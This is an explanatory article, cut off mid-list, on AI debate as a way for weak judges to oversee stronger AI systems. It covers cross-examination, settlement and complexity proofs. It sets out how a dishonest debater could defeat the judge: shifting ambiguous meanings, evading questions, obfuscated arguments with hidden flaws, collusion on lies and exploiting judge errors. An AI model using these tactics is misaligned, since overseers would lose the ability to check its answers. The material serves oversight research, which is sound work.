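# How AI debate protocols fare when debaters contradict each other directly

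## The debate game and the ways debaters can challenge each other

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually weaker or less informed than either, decides which side is right. Developers could use the verdict to check a single answer or as the reward signal for training the systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the method, and most later work starts from its version of the game.

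AI debate is meant to address a problem with training on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot, training rewards a model for merely sounding truthful. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

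Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. For others, they can at least recognise success. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. Harder tasks can have answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its objection may itself be mistaken and need criticism in turn. Debate lets this exchange continue until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

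### The rules of the game

The basic version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters make short statements, in turn or simultaneously, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

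The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing". Because the game is zero-sum, neither debater gains by leaving a false statement unchallenged. Irving and colleagues considered a softer rule that rewards both debaters when both are honest, but worried that it would make matters worse because nobody has an independent definition of honesty to apply, so the debaters could collude on lies that fit together.

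The usual plan is to train one model in both roles (self-play), which keeps the sides equally strong. If one debater were much stronger, it could tell lies that the other could not refute. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer.

The debate game depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and a model that learns to win also learns to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

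OpenAI, where the three worked, announced the proposal in 2018 with a holiday example. A user asks for the best place to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and the user has no good way to tell whether anywhere is better. Bob says Bali, which sounds convincing because it is warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport will not arrive in time, a problem the user had not considered. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the user's mind.

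The user's confidence during the debate is a poor guide to when to stop. Bali may have seemed obviously right after Bob's first statement, and it seemed impossible after Alice's reply. The debaters don't list the considerations on both sides, such as Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer. Each statement attacks the one before it, so the exchange follows a single line through a potentially enormous tree of arguments. In complexity theory, this narrowing lets a judge with modest computing power settle very hard questions. A debater who changes their line of argument loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Hawaii", she would in effect have admitted that Bali beats Alaska. A single exposed flaw is also enough to lose the debate, unlike in competitive debating between people, where judges penalise a team for leaving any argument unanswered.

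*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) restates the hope that debaters will zoom in on flaws in each other's arguments until a human can directly judge what remains. This requires that the judge be able to check the last disputed fact. Irving and colleagues note that debaters can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. In the passport dispute, by contrast, the user can look up processing times. A subtler problem is that debaters only contradict each other where they disagree, so a debate can rest on a premise that both of them accept and the judge wrongly rejects.

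The order of speaking affects how much debaters contradict each other. With alternating turns, debaters can answer their opponent in every statement after the first, but nobody can reply to the last speaker. With simultaneous turns, each debater writes without seeing the other's current statement, so neither can answer the other's opening until the next round.

### Rebuttal, cross-examination and settlement

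Debaters can challenge each other directly in three ways, which differ in how much of the dispute reaches the judge.

In a rebuttal, as in the holiday example, a later statement answers the opponent's argument, and the judge reads both. In a common variant, proposer-critic debate, one model (the proposer) gives an answer and another (the critic) assesses it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, run this variant with simultaneous speeches, but their critic reads the proposed answer before taking a position on it, so its opening is already a reply. Cutting the rebuttal rounds from such a debate removes the later exchanges but leaves the original contradiction in place, which matters when interpreting results about whether "rebuttal" helps.

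Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate. The judge does not see the questioning, but the debater can show the judge the copy's answers. This guards against debaters changing what they mean. Suppose that Bob's "two weeks" could mean two weeks from today, or two weeks from an appointment that the user has yet to book. In open debate, Bob can wait to see which reading Alice attacks and then claim to have meant the other one. The copy has not seen the attack, so it cannot tell which reading will help Bob. Alice can attack the reading the copy gives, and if Bob later claims the other one, she can show the judge the contradiction.

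In settlement, the debaters try to resolve the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such protocol, based on human mediation techniques. Two models start with different answers. In each turn, each model reads the other's last argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, inference or subquestion on which the disagreement depends. It then revises its confidence and either keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when the models agree or after five turns. They may agree on the right answer, agree on a wrong one (an "agreement trap"), or still disagree at the end.

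The judge in this protocol gets the transcript at the end, but this makes little difference in practice, because the judge accepted the agreed answer in 363 of 365 cases with one pair of models and in all 242 cases with another. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a fundamentally dishonest model would leave settlement and debate similarly vulnerable. This large assumption sets aside the danger that two systems with a common goal might agree on something false, which is why Irving and colleagues insisted on a zero-sum game.

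"Bypassing the judge" can mean either cross-examination or settlement. After cross-examination, the judge still decides between two opposed sides, with some extra evidence, whereas a successful settlement usually leaves nothing to decide. Judge hacking differs from both because the debater argues to the judge in the normal way and wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks this failure during training. Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate in the sense used here, where the participants argue to a judge, from the separate literature on "multi-agent debate", in which models discuss a problem in rounds and take a majority vote.

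### What experimenters compare debate with

Experimenters test whether a debate helps by giving the same judge the same questions with and without it. The simplest comparison is with the judge answering alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions of this comparison for questions about an article. The judge answers without the article to provide a baseline, and with it to show how well the same model could do if it had the debaters' information.

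In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge without an opponent. In Michael and colleagues' design, the consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge reads as much argument in each round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser's endorsement of an answer is no evidence that it is correct. This also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues note about their own results. They suggest that a significant margin over a judge working alone would be strong evidence for debate.

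Double consultancy is used less in the literature than other comparisons, but it bears most closely on direct contradiction. In Jiang and colleagues' version, two models each argue for their own answer over five turns without seeing the other's case, and the judge then reads both. A difference in results between double consultancy and debate shows what the exchange adds beyond a second opinion. Elasky and colleagues build up to debate in smaller steps. The judge model first solves the task itself, then sees only the proposer's answer, then the answer with the proposer's defence of it, and finally the critic's case as well.

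### Hidden information and full view

In 2018 few AI systems were more capable than the people who would judge them, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. The debaters' extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning.

Michael and colleagues ran a hidden-information task of this type. The debaters read a science-fiction story averaging about 6,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the judge never saw. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as verbatim. General knowledge hardly helped because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge began within five percentage points of an even split.

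Contradiction can give new facts to a judge who cannot see the whole text. If Alice quotes selectively, Bob can quote the passage she left out. When the judge sees everything from the start, such as a programming problem and the proposed program, a critic can still help, but only by pointing to something the judge can check, such as an input on which the program fails.

A good result on the first type of task is therefore weak evidence about the second. Elasky and colleagues read the earlier literature as showing that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. Jiang and colleagues go further and call the hidden text an artificial barrier, which seems a bit too strong. As Michael and colleagues point out, language models draw on far more text than any one supervisor could read,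 so real overseers will often lack information as well as skill.

### Assigned and chosen positions

Experimenters also have to decide who picks the sides. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose freely, even if both ended up defending the same answer, so that training would not require any system to deceive people. In their own experiment, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, it is the best strategy. Assigning sides also ensures that every question produces a dispute. But when a model defends an answer it would never have given, the debate shows little about whether the judge can catch the errors the model would make on its own.

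Letting debaters choose their positions gets closer to that. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater argues for the answer it would give if asked directly, and the opponent has to take the other side. "Open consultancy" is the same setup without an opponent. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose too, so the critic may agree with the proposer. Jiang and colleagues have two models answer independently and keep only the questions that exactly one of them gets right.

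When a model chooses which side to argue, a judge can score well just by trusting it. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the model chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions that came without an article. A judge who believed every open consultant on those questions would score 84% without catching any errors, but would score 50% if a coin toss assigned the consultant's side. Elasky and colleagues deal with this by reporting macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who always agrees with the proposer scores badly.

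None of these design choices determines what the judge does with an objection. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between a judge who treats the critic's position as a claim to verify and one who treats it as testimony to summarise. When debaters contradict each other directly, the question is which of these the judge does. Bob's remark about expedited passports could be treated either way. If the user looks up the processing time, that settles the point, regardless of who raised it. But if the user only notes that Alice calls the trip impossible and Bob calls it possible, they have no more reason than before to believe either.

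## Proofs that a weak judge can settle a contradiction

In the mathematical theory of debate, the judge treats an objection as a claim to verify and checks the last fact in dispute. Researchers have used this model to work out the hardest questions a judge with little time can settle when both debaters are far more capable than the judge.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists group problems into classes by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input, n. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Four of these classes are relevant here.

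- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a polynomial-time judge could not even read it.

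Each class contains the one before it. Most researchers believe each is also strictly larger, but nobody has proved this for any neighbouring pair.

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge who answers alone can settle problems in P. If one adviser supplies a proof, the judge can settle problems in NP. With an opponent, Alice makes a statement x, Bob makes any reply y, and the judge applies a test H to the question q and both statements. If both play as well as possible, Alice wins exactly when

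∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some x for which every possible y leaves the test in Alice's favour. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE. More precisely, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

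The proof is two lines long, because every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the underlying idea to work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, idealised computers whose choices switch between two opposed players.

The judge does not strictly need two debaters for this, since Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted adviser. However, his method requires an exact mathematical definition of the judge's test, which nobody has for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem fails once the calculation includes calls to a black box, such as asking a person for an opinion. Making two advisers compete avoids this problem. This is probably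 the best theoretical reason to have AI systems contradict each other rather than to question one of them very carefully.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-adviser proofs to some calculations with black-box calls. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes recent results of this kind that require either that the calculation still comes out right when a small fraction of the black box's answers are corrupted, or that the black box has a simple algebraic structure. Human opinion may not meet either condition.

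### The halving game

Irving and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the problem of counting primes. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but counting the primes among n-bit numbers takes exponential time with the best known algorithm.

Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are actually 172. She must also say how many of them are no greater than 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, she is committed to 76 in the upper half, where there are only 75. Bob, who has counted the primes, disputes the upper half. Alice then has to split her 76 between 513–768 and 769–1,024. If she says 38 and 38, Bob disputes the second range, which contains only 37 primes. Because two true counts can't add up to a false total, Bob can always find a false count to dispute. After ten halvings, one number is left. Alice might have to claim that 1,001 is prime, and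 the judge would find that it is 7 × 11 × 13.

If Alice had told the truth, she could have given true figures at every split, and Bob would have had no false half to attack. Her best strategy is therefore to start with the right total.

The same game settles disputes about long calculations. Alice states the result after 1,024 steps and the intermediate state after 512. Bob picks the half that contains an error, Alice gives the state at its midpoint, and they continue. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 steps to one, and twenty are enough for more than a million. Each additional halving doubles the length of calculation the judge can handle, so a short debate can settle a dispute about an exponentially long calculation. The calculation has to be deterministic, because if a step involves a random draw, Alice and Bob can honestly get different results.

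A judge who has checked only one step has reason to accept a conclusion about all 1,024 because Bob had an incentive to lead the debate to a false step and the ability to find one. The theorem assumes that he always picks a half containing a false step if there is one. If he did so only 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, he would expose a false result after ten halvings only about 60% of the time, because one wrong choice leaves Alice with steps she can defend truthfully.

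*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a forum post that ranks oversight methods by the problems they can solve, adds that debate reaches a smaller class than PSPACE if one drops the assumption of optimal play and counts only the problems whose answers the judge can verify. Irving and colleagues also called the complexity results analogies and did not expect trainable systems to achieve all of PSPACE. The results show that the judge's weakness need not be the limiting factor.

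### How little the judge has to read

When the judge is a person, reading time matters too. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the transcript, to decide correctly. The transcript can be much longer.

The basic technique in these proofs works on a logic circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose the circuit has 1,024 gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her account or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number (10 bits) and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs (3 bits), a total of 13 bits from a transcript more than a thousand bits long. For a circuit with s gates, the bound on the number of bits read is log₂ s + 3.

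The number 10 is the same as in the halving game, where Bob's ten choices between two halves picked out one of 1,024 numbers. Here he names the place in a single objection, because Alice has already written everything down. So a debate can replace many rounds of contradiction with one if the opening is much longer. This isn't possible for an exponentially long calculation, which Alice could never finish writing.

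The main theorem applies the technique to the judge's own calculation. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would calculate a verdict, and Bob points to a gate with an error. The judge checks only that gate. Because the calculation has polynomial size, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of n.

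The converse also holds. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each location in light of the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different locations across all possible debates. If ℓ is proportional to log n, that is a polynomial number, so the debaters can drop the rest of the transcript, and the judge's whole procedure fits in a table of polynomial size. The theorem therefore gives an exact match:

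PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

Here f is a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input, and DQC(f) is its debate query complexity. The "/poly" means the judge may also use a polynomial-size table prepared in advance for each input length.

No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to read any of its n bits, which takes at least log₂ n queries. A judge that chooses at random where to read, and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

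The upper bound on the judge's queries in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem depends on the size of the judge's calculation, which varies with the problem. For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, the bound is only about 43 queries if the calculation takes n² gates and about 63 if it takes n³. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries regardless of how complex the problem is, which is too generous a reading of their theorem. Twenty is log₂ of a million, the minimum for a question that depends on every bit.

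A bigger difficulty is that Alice has to write out the judge's reasoning as a circuit that everyone knows. She can do this if the judge is a program, but no such circuit is available for a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters cannot see how the judge works, and whether debates between real language models come close to the logarithmic figure.

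### When a claim changes its meaning

To pick the false half, Bob has to know exactly what Alice has claimed, which is easy with numbers but not with ordinary language. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describes this problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so debaters could rarely define their terms precisely. The one defending the wrong answer could exploit this, as Bob could with his ambiguous "two weeks" in the passport dispute.

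In the general form of the trick, Alice argues that X is true, that X implies Y, and that Y is therefore true. X has two reasonable readings, one that is true but does not imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If Bob disputes X, Alice defends the true reading. If he disputes the inference, she switches to the reading that implies Y. She can defend each step separately, although no single reading supports both.

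For example, suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports her total by claiming that there are "3 primes between 0 and 5" (2, 3 and 5) and "2 primes between 5 and 10" (5 and 7). If both ranges include 5, each count is correct, but adding them counts 5 twice. Otherwise, at least one of the counts is wrong.

| Where 5 belongs | Primes "between 0 and 5" | Primes "between 5 and 10" | What fails |
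|---|---|---|---|
| Lower range only | 3 | 1 | The claim about the upper range |
| Upper range only | 2 | 2 | The claim about the lower range |
| Both ranges | 3 | 2 | The addition, which counts 5 twice |

Bob has to choose one target, and Alice can answer by moving to another row of the table.

The judge can't simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters also have limited space and will sometimes be vague. In the primes example, Bob could ask Alice what she means by "between". Barnes and colleagues worry more about concepts that would take more text to define precisely than the judge can read. For these concepts, at least two readings remain however many questions Bob asks, and Alice can choose between them after she sees his attack.

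Ambiguity can also hide agreement between two debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to an assigned general stance on the topic. They expected that, without this rule, models fine-tuned to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and only word it differently.

### Questioning a copy

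Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as the remedy. Bob can ask about something Alice wrote earlier, and a copy of Alice from the moment she wrote it answers. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. Bob can repeat the question to fresh copies a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

An experimenter can easily copy a language model by running it again without the text written after the point in question.

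In the primes example, Bob asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob now knows that 5 belongs to the lower range, so he disputes the claim about the upper range, where the only prime is 7. The judge can immediately check the claim against the definition. With a different definition, Bob would have disputed a different row of the table.

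Any consistent answer Alice gives is open to attack, because Bob chooses what to attack after hearing it. If her copies answer unpredictably instead, Bob can show the judge two incompatible answers from her about the same sentence.

A less tidy example is a physics puzzle about what happens to the water level when floating ice with a large air bubble inside it melts. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, or just the ice. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the total displacement, counting the air, stays the same. Bob asks which she means, and Barnes and colleagues consider three possible replies.

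- If the copies usually reply that Alice means only the ice, Bob attacks the conclusion. Greater displacement by the ice does not imply greater displacement overall, which is what would make the water spill.
- If they usually reply that she means the ice and the air together, Bob attacks the premise. The air does not sink lower in the water. It escapes.
- If they refuse to answer, or reply that neither description is right, Bob rephrases the question to meet their stated concerns. If that fails, he quotes the refusals to the judge as evidence of evasion.

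Bob can point to a definite flaw in either of the first two replies, but for the last he needs the judge to recognise and penalise evasion, which again takes judgement. Barnes and colleagues argue that evasion should still weaken Alice's position, because if her copy won't say whether a claim is true, she shouldn't be able to rely on it later. However, they thought that a dishonest strategy that could break cross-examination might exist, and that it would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

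Readers of the report asked whether honest debaters could have the same problem. An honest argument might use x to mean 2 in one line and, after squaring it, 4 in a later one. The reader who raised this expected that showing the surrounding text would make the meaning clear.

### Substitutes for people who cannot be copied

Experiments with human debaters need some other way to produce the same incentives. Barnes and colleagues described two.

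In backtracking, if Alice gives Bob an answer he did not expect, the debate returns to the round his question was about. Alice confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to make different moves. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which is as good as both having committed themselves at the start. But a debater who expects to lose can keep backtracking forever, and even without stalling, a debate could take exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues ask the players to act in good faith, and argue that relying on good faith is acceptable when the purpose is to imitate a mechanism that AI systems would use without it.

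The alternative uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, on what they mean. If Bob suspects Alice has tailored an answer to later events, he can challenge it. Alice's partner then comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the point the question was about, and answers the same question. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is correct, Bob's team wins the debate. If Alice has been changing her story, the two answers should differ recognisably.

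Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and readers soon found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that thinks it has less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should issue a challenge, even if a wrong guess means losing. A dishonest team will often be in that position, so the challenge improves its odds. One reader called this a fatal flaw and argued that a challenge made without good reason should almost never win.

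Challenges also leak information. Bob's partner reads the whole debate, so a team deciding between two possible answers could call a challenge to pass on the context that shows which one to give. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from calling one.

One suggested fix was to allow only yes-or-no questions and give Bob the win whenever Alice and her partner answer differently. Nobody would have to guess, and Bob's partner could stay outside. But Bob could ask a question so obscure that two honest people might well disagree. Alice and her partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything, though randomly reversing the wording of the question would prevent this. Yes-or-no questions also expose less cheating. In a word-guessing game, a cheat who keeps switching the secret word can answer every yes-or-no question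 consistently, but asking the cheat's partner to name the word from the cheat's notes would expose the trick.

These objections all concern imitating copies of a debater. If the debaters are language models, the experimenter can make real copies, so the imitation is unnecessary.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets a judge settle a larger class of problems. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could search every possible debate using only about as much memory as one transcript takes. In particular, the halving game fails when the calculation's working memory is too large for the judge to read.

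Suppose Alice makes a false claim about such a calculation. She has to state what the memory contained at the midpoint, but she can only give a loose description that fits a huge number of exact states. Some of these states follow correctly from the start of the calculation and others lead correctly to the end she claims, but none does both. As in the iceberg debate, Bob knows that one half must be wrong, but Alice can defend whichever half he attacks.

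Bob can handle the first halving because exactly one midpoint state follows from the start and exactly one leads to Alice's claimed end. These two states differ in at least one bit, so Bob can ask for that bit and choose his half based on the answer. After the next halving, the start and end of the disputed stretch may be vague. There can then be exponentially many candidate midpoints on each side, and no reasonable number of questions will separate them.

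With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step of the calculation. The copy is not told what Bob has asked other copies or which part of the calculation the debate has reached, so its answer cannot depend on either. The answers the copies would give therefore form one huge fixed table of the whole calculation, which nobody has to write out.

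Since the table starts correctly and ends with a false result, it contains a false step. Bob finds that step by predicting the copies' answers, and picks his halves to reach it. The step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them. If Alice gives values that would make the step correct, at least one of them must contradict the table. Bob asks several copies about that bit and shows the judge an answer that contradicts Alice's. This works even if the copies answer partly at random, as long as each bit has a majority answer, because after enough repetitions Bob will very probably get an answer he can use.

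A proof can replace the calculation. To defend a "yes" answer to a NEXP problem, Alice claims that a proof exists, which may be exponentially long. Her copies' answers about individual bits determine what the proof contains. Bob looks for a place where it breaks the rules, and the judge checks that place. If the proof is sound, Bob finds no violation. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a later version of the forum ranking, places debate with cross-examination at NEXP. Several rival oversight proposals rank between plain debate and debate with cross-examination, in the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

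### What cross-examination assumes

The NEXP argument requires Bob to predict what Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making both debaters copies of one model, so that each knows what the other knows. Readers doubted that this follows, because two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. One reply was that the debaters could share their internal computation as well as their trained parameters, which would in effect be consulting one model twice. That would make prediction easier, but the system would have to be designed to do it, since simply prompting a model to play both sides would not be enough.

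The copies must also be unable to communicate. Leaving later messages out of their input prevents literal communication, but Alice still has a reason to want her copies to coordinate. She needs them to agree with one another so that Bob can't show a contradiction, and she needs Bob, who is also a copy of her, to be unable to predict them.

Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides choose, at least one side would want to switch. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose if they make different moves. In the ordinary game, the solution is to play at random. In the team version, teammates who randomise separately will often fail to match, and if they follow a fixed rule, the other team can work it out.

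This could be a serious problem for training. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both sides would tell the truth at every equilibrium of the debate game, and that self-play would find one. If no equilibrium exists, training cannot converge to one, and the debaters' behaviour may keep shifting. Barnes and colleagues expected "strange and/or unstable behaviour", but they had not trained a model this way to check.

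The judge must assume that at least one debater is completely honest. A debater who tells a provable lie therefore loses, and the judge accepts any claim that both sides endorse. This is much easier than weighing two whole cases against each other. The assumption may be false, but according to the paper it doesn't have to be true. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, honesty is the best strategy no matter how the judge decides between two liars.

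That defence works better for perfect players than for learners. Early in training, both debaters may be somewhat dishonest, and a judge who recognises only complete honesty gives them no reason to become slightly more honest. One reader thought there would be some pressure towards honesty, since the debater who lies more often will tend to get caught first. The strength of that pressure would depend on how judges treat lies about side issues, because a debater who gets caught will argue that the point was irrelevant.

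Judges also have to decide how to treat conceded objections. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and the debate then moves to one of the challenged objections. If no challenged objection remains, the judge should assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection as valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this assumption is wrong, because debaters concede and object for tactical reasons. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with better odds than that, whether or not it is sound. The opponent will challenge it only if that gives them a better chance of winning than conceding it.

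Finally, a debater who cannot win may try to force a draw by creating delay or confusion. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination might provide new ways to do this, but they were mainly concerned about arguments so long or confusing that neither side can find the mistake. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false and still not know which half to attack. The proofs of the PSPACE and NEXP results exclude this case by assuming that he has unlimited computing power. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, is designed to handle such arguments but does not use counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination without losing protection against such arguments as an open problem.

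## Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE and NEXP proofs don't cover debaters who know that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. Barnes and colleagues described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Two later protocols are meant to avoid it, and both change what the critic has to do.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 2,048-bit number N is prime. N is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each. Bob can use a quick standard test to find out that she is wrong, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number, and the RSA encryption system relies on this. Alice supports her claim by splitting the range up to the square root of N in half and claiming that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false. If Bob could tell which one, here and at every later split, he could factor N in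 about a thousand steps. Since he can't, he has to guess, and he exposes Alice only if he guesses right about a thousand times in a row.

Guessing also does badly in much smaller arguments. If one of 1,024 claims is false, a random challenge finds it about 0.1% of the time, and Bob would need about 710 debates for a 50% chance of finding it at least once. In nearly all of those debates, training would reward Alice for a false answer.

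Alice can do this without a number theory puzzle. To defend a false conclusion F, she can pick a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and claim both A and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her two claims is false, and nobody knows which. She can then split each claim X again, using a new uncertain statement Y, into "if Y, then X" and "if that conditional is true, then X". A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds of splitting, exactly one of the 1,024 claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

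An honest argument can look the same to the judge. If Alice gives 1,024 steps that are all true, a dishonest Bob can still insist that there is a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge checks a few steps and finds nothing wrong. The judge therefore has no good default, since siding with Alice rewards obfuscation and siding with Bob means rejecting every long argument.

In the factoring case, Bob could probably persuade the judge that failing to find a factor proves little. Barnes and colleagues found this harder in physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying. An expert may be suspicious because they sense, from many earlier problems, that a certain approach tends to get messy, and that sense is hard to justify step by step to a layperson.

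Their earlier report has a version with counting. Suppose both debaters can count the primes exactly in stretches of up to 1,000 numbers, but can only estimate the count in longer stretches, with errors that average out to zero. They also know that one stretch of 1,024,000 numbers contains exactly 50,000 primes. Alice claims it contains 50,016. She estimates the count in each half, then adjusts both estimates by the same amount so that they add up to 50,016. On average, each adjusted estimate is 8 too high, an error much too small for Bob to detect with his own estimates.

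The next split leaves each quarter about 4 too high, and the two after that reduce the error to 2 and then 1. Counts are whole numbers, so from then on most of Alice's claims are exactly right. About 16 errors remain among the 1,024 short stretches that the debaters can check. If Bob chooses at random, each choice rules out about half of the errors he could still have caught. After four choices, he can expect only one error to remain within reach, but he still has six choices to make, and he reaches an error only about 1.6% of the time.

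Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem. It works against ambiguity because Alice decides what her words mean, so an earlier copy of her can reveal the meaning, but she has no such control over where the factors of N are. Her copies will consistently answer that there is no factor in the lower half and none in the upper half, and they know no more than Bob about which answer is false. In the NEXP proof, Bob predicts the copies' answers and then searches them for a mistake. With limited computing power, he may still be able to predict any one answer, but he can't search a table of exponentially many answers.

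Barnes and colleagues concluded that judges can trust an argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by challenging it at random. They can do this if the argument is short compared with the computing power available, or if it is so robust that it could be wrong only if it had many flaws at once. Each of the two later protocols relies on one of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

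Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this protocol, Alice must write out an argument that Bob can check from beginning to end. It is called doubly efficient because an honest debater needs little more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. The honest side wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

The simplest version applies the circuit-checking technique to a calculation of T steps, some of which need a person's judgement. Alice does the whole calculation and Bob repeats it. If he disputes a step that needs judgement, the judge asks a person. Each honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human opinions stays constant regardless of T. During training, the debaters predict what people would say at the judgement steps where the judge doesn't ask anyone.

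Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out the flaw, and Bob has time to read any argument she has time to write. She couldn't claim in full that N has no factors, because that would take about 2^1,024 lines.

People don't all give the same answer to a question of judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for random opinions. Each step has the same structure.

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes".
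2. The debaters jointly draw a random number and use it to choose "yes" or "no" with that probability.
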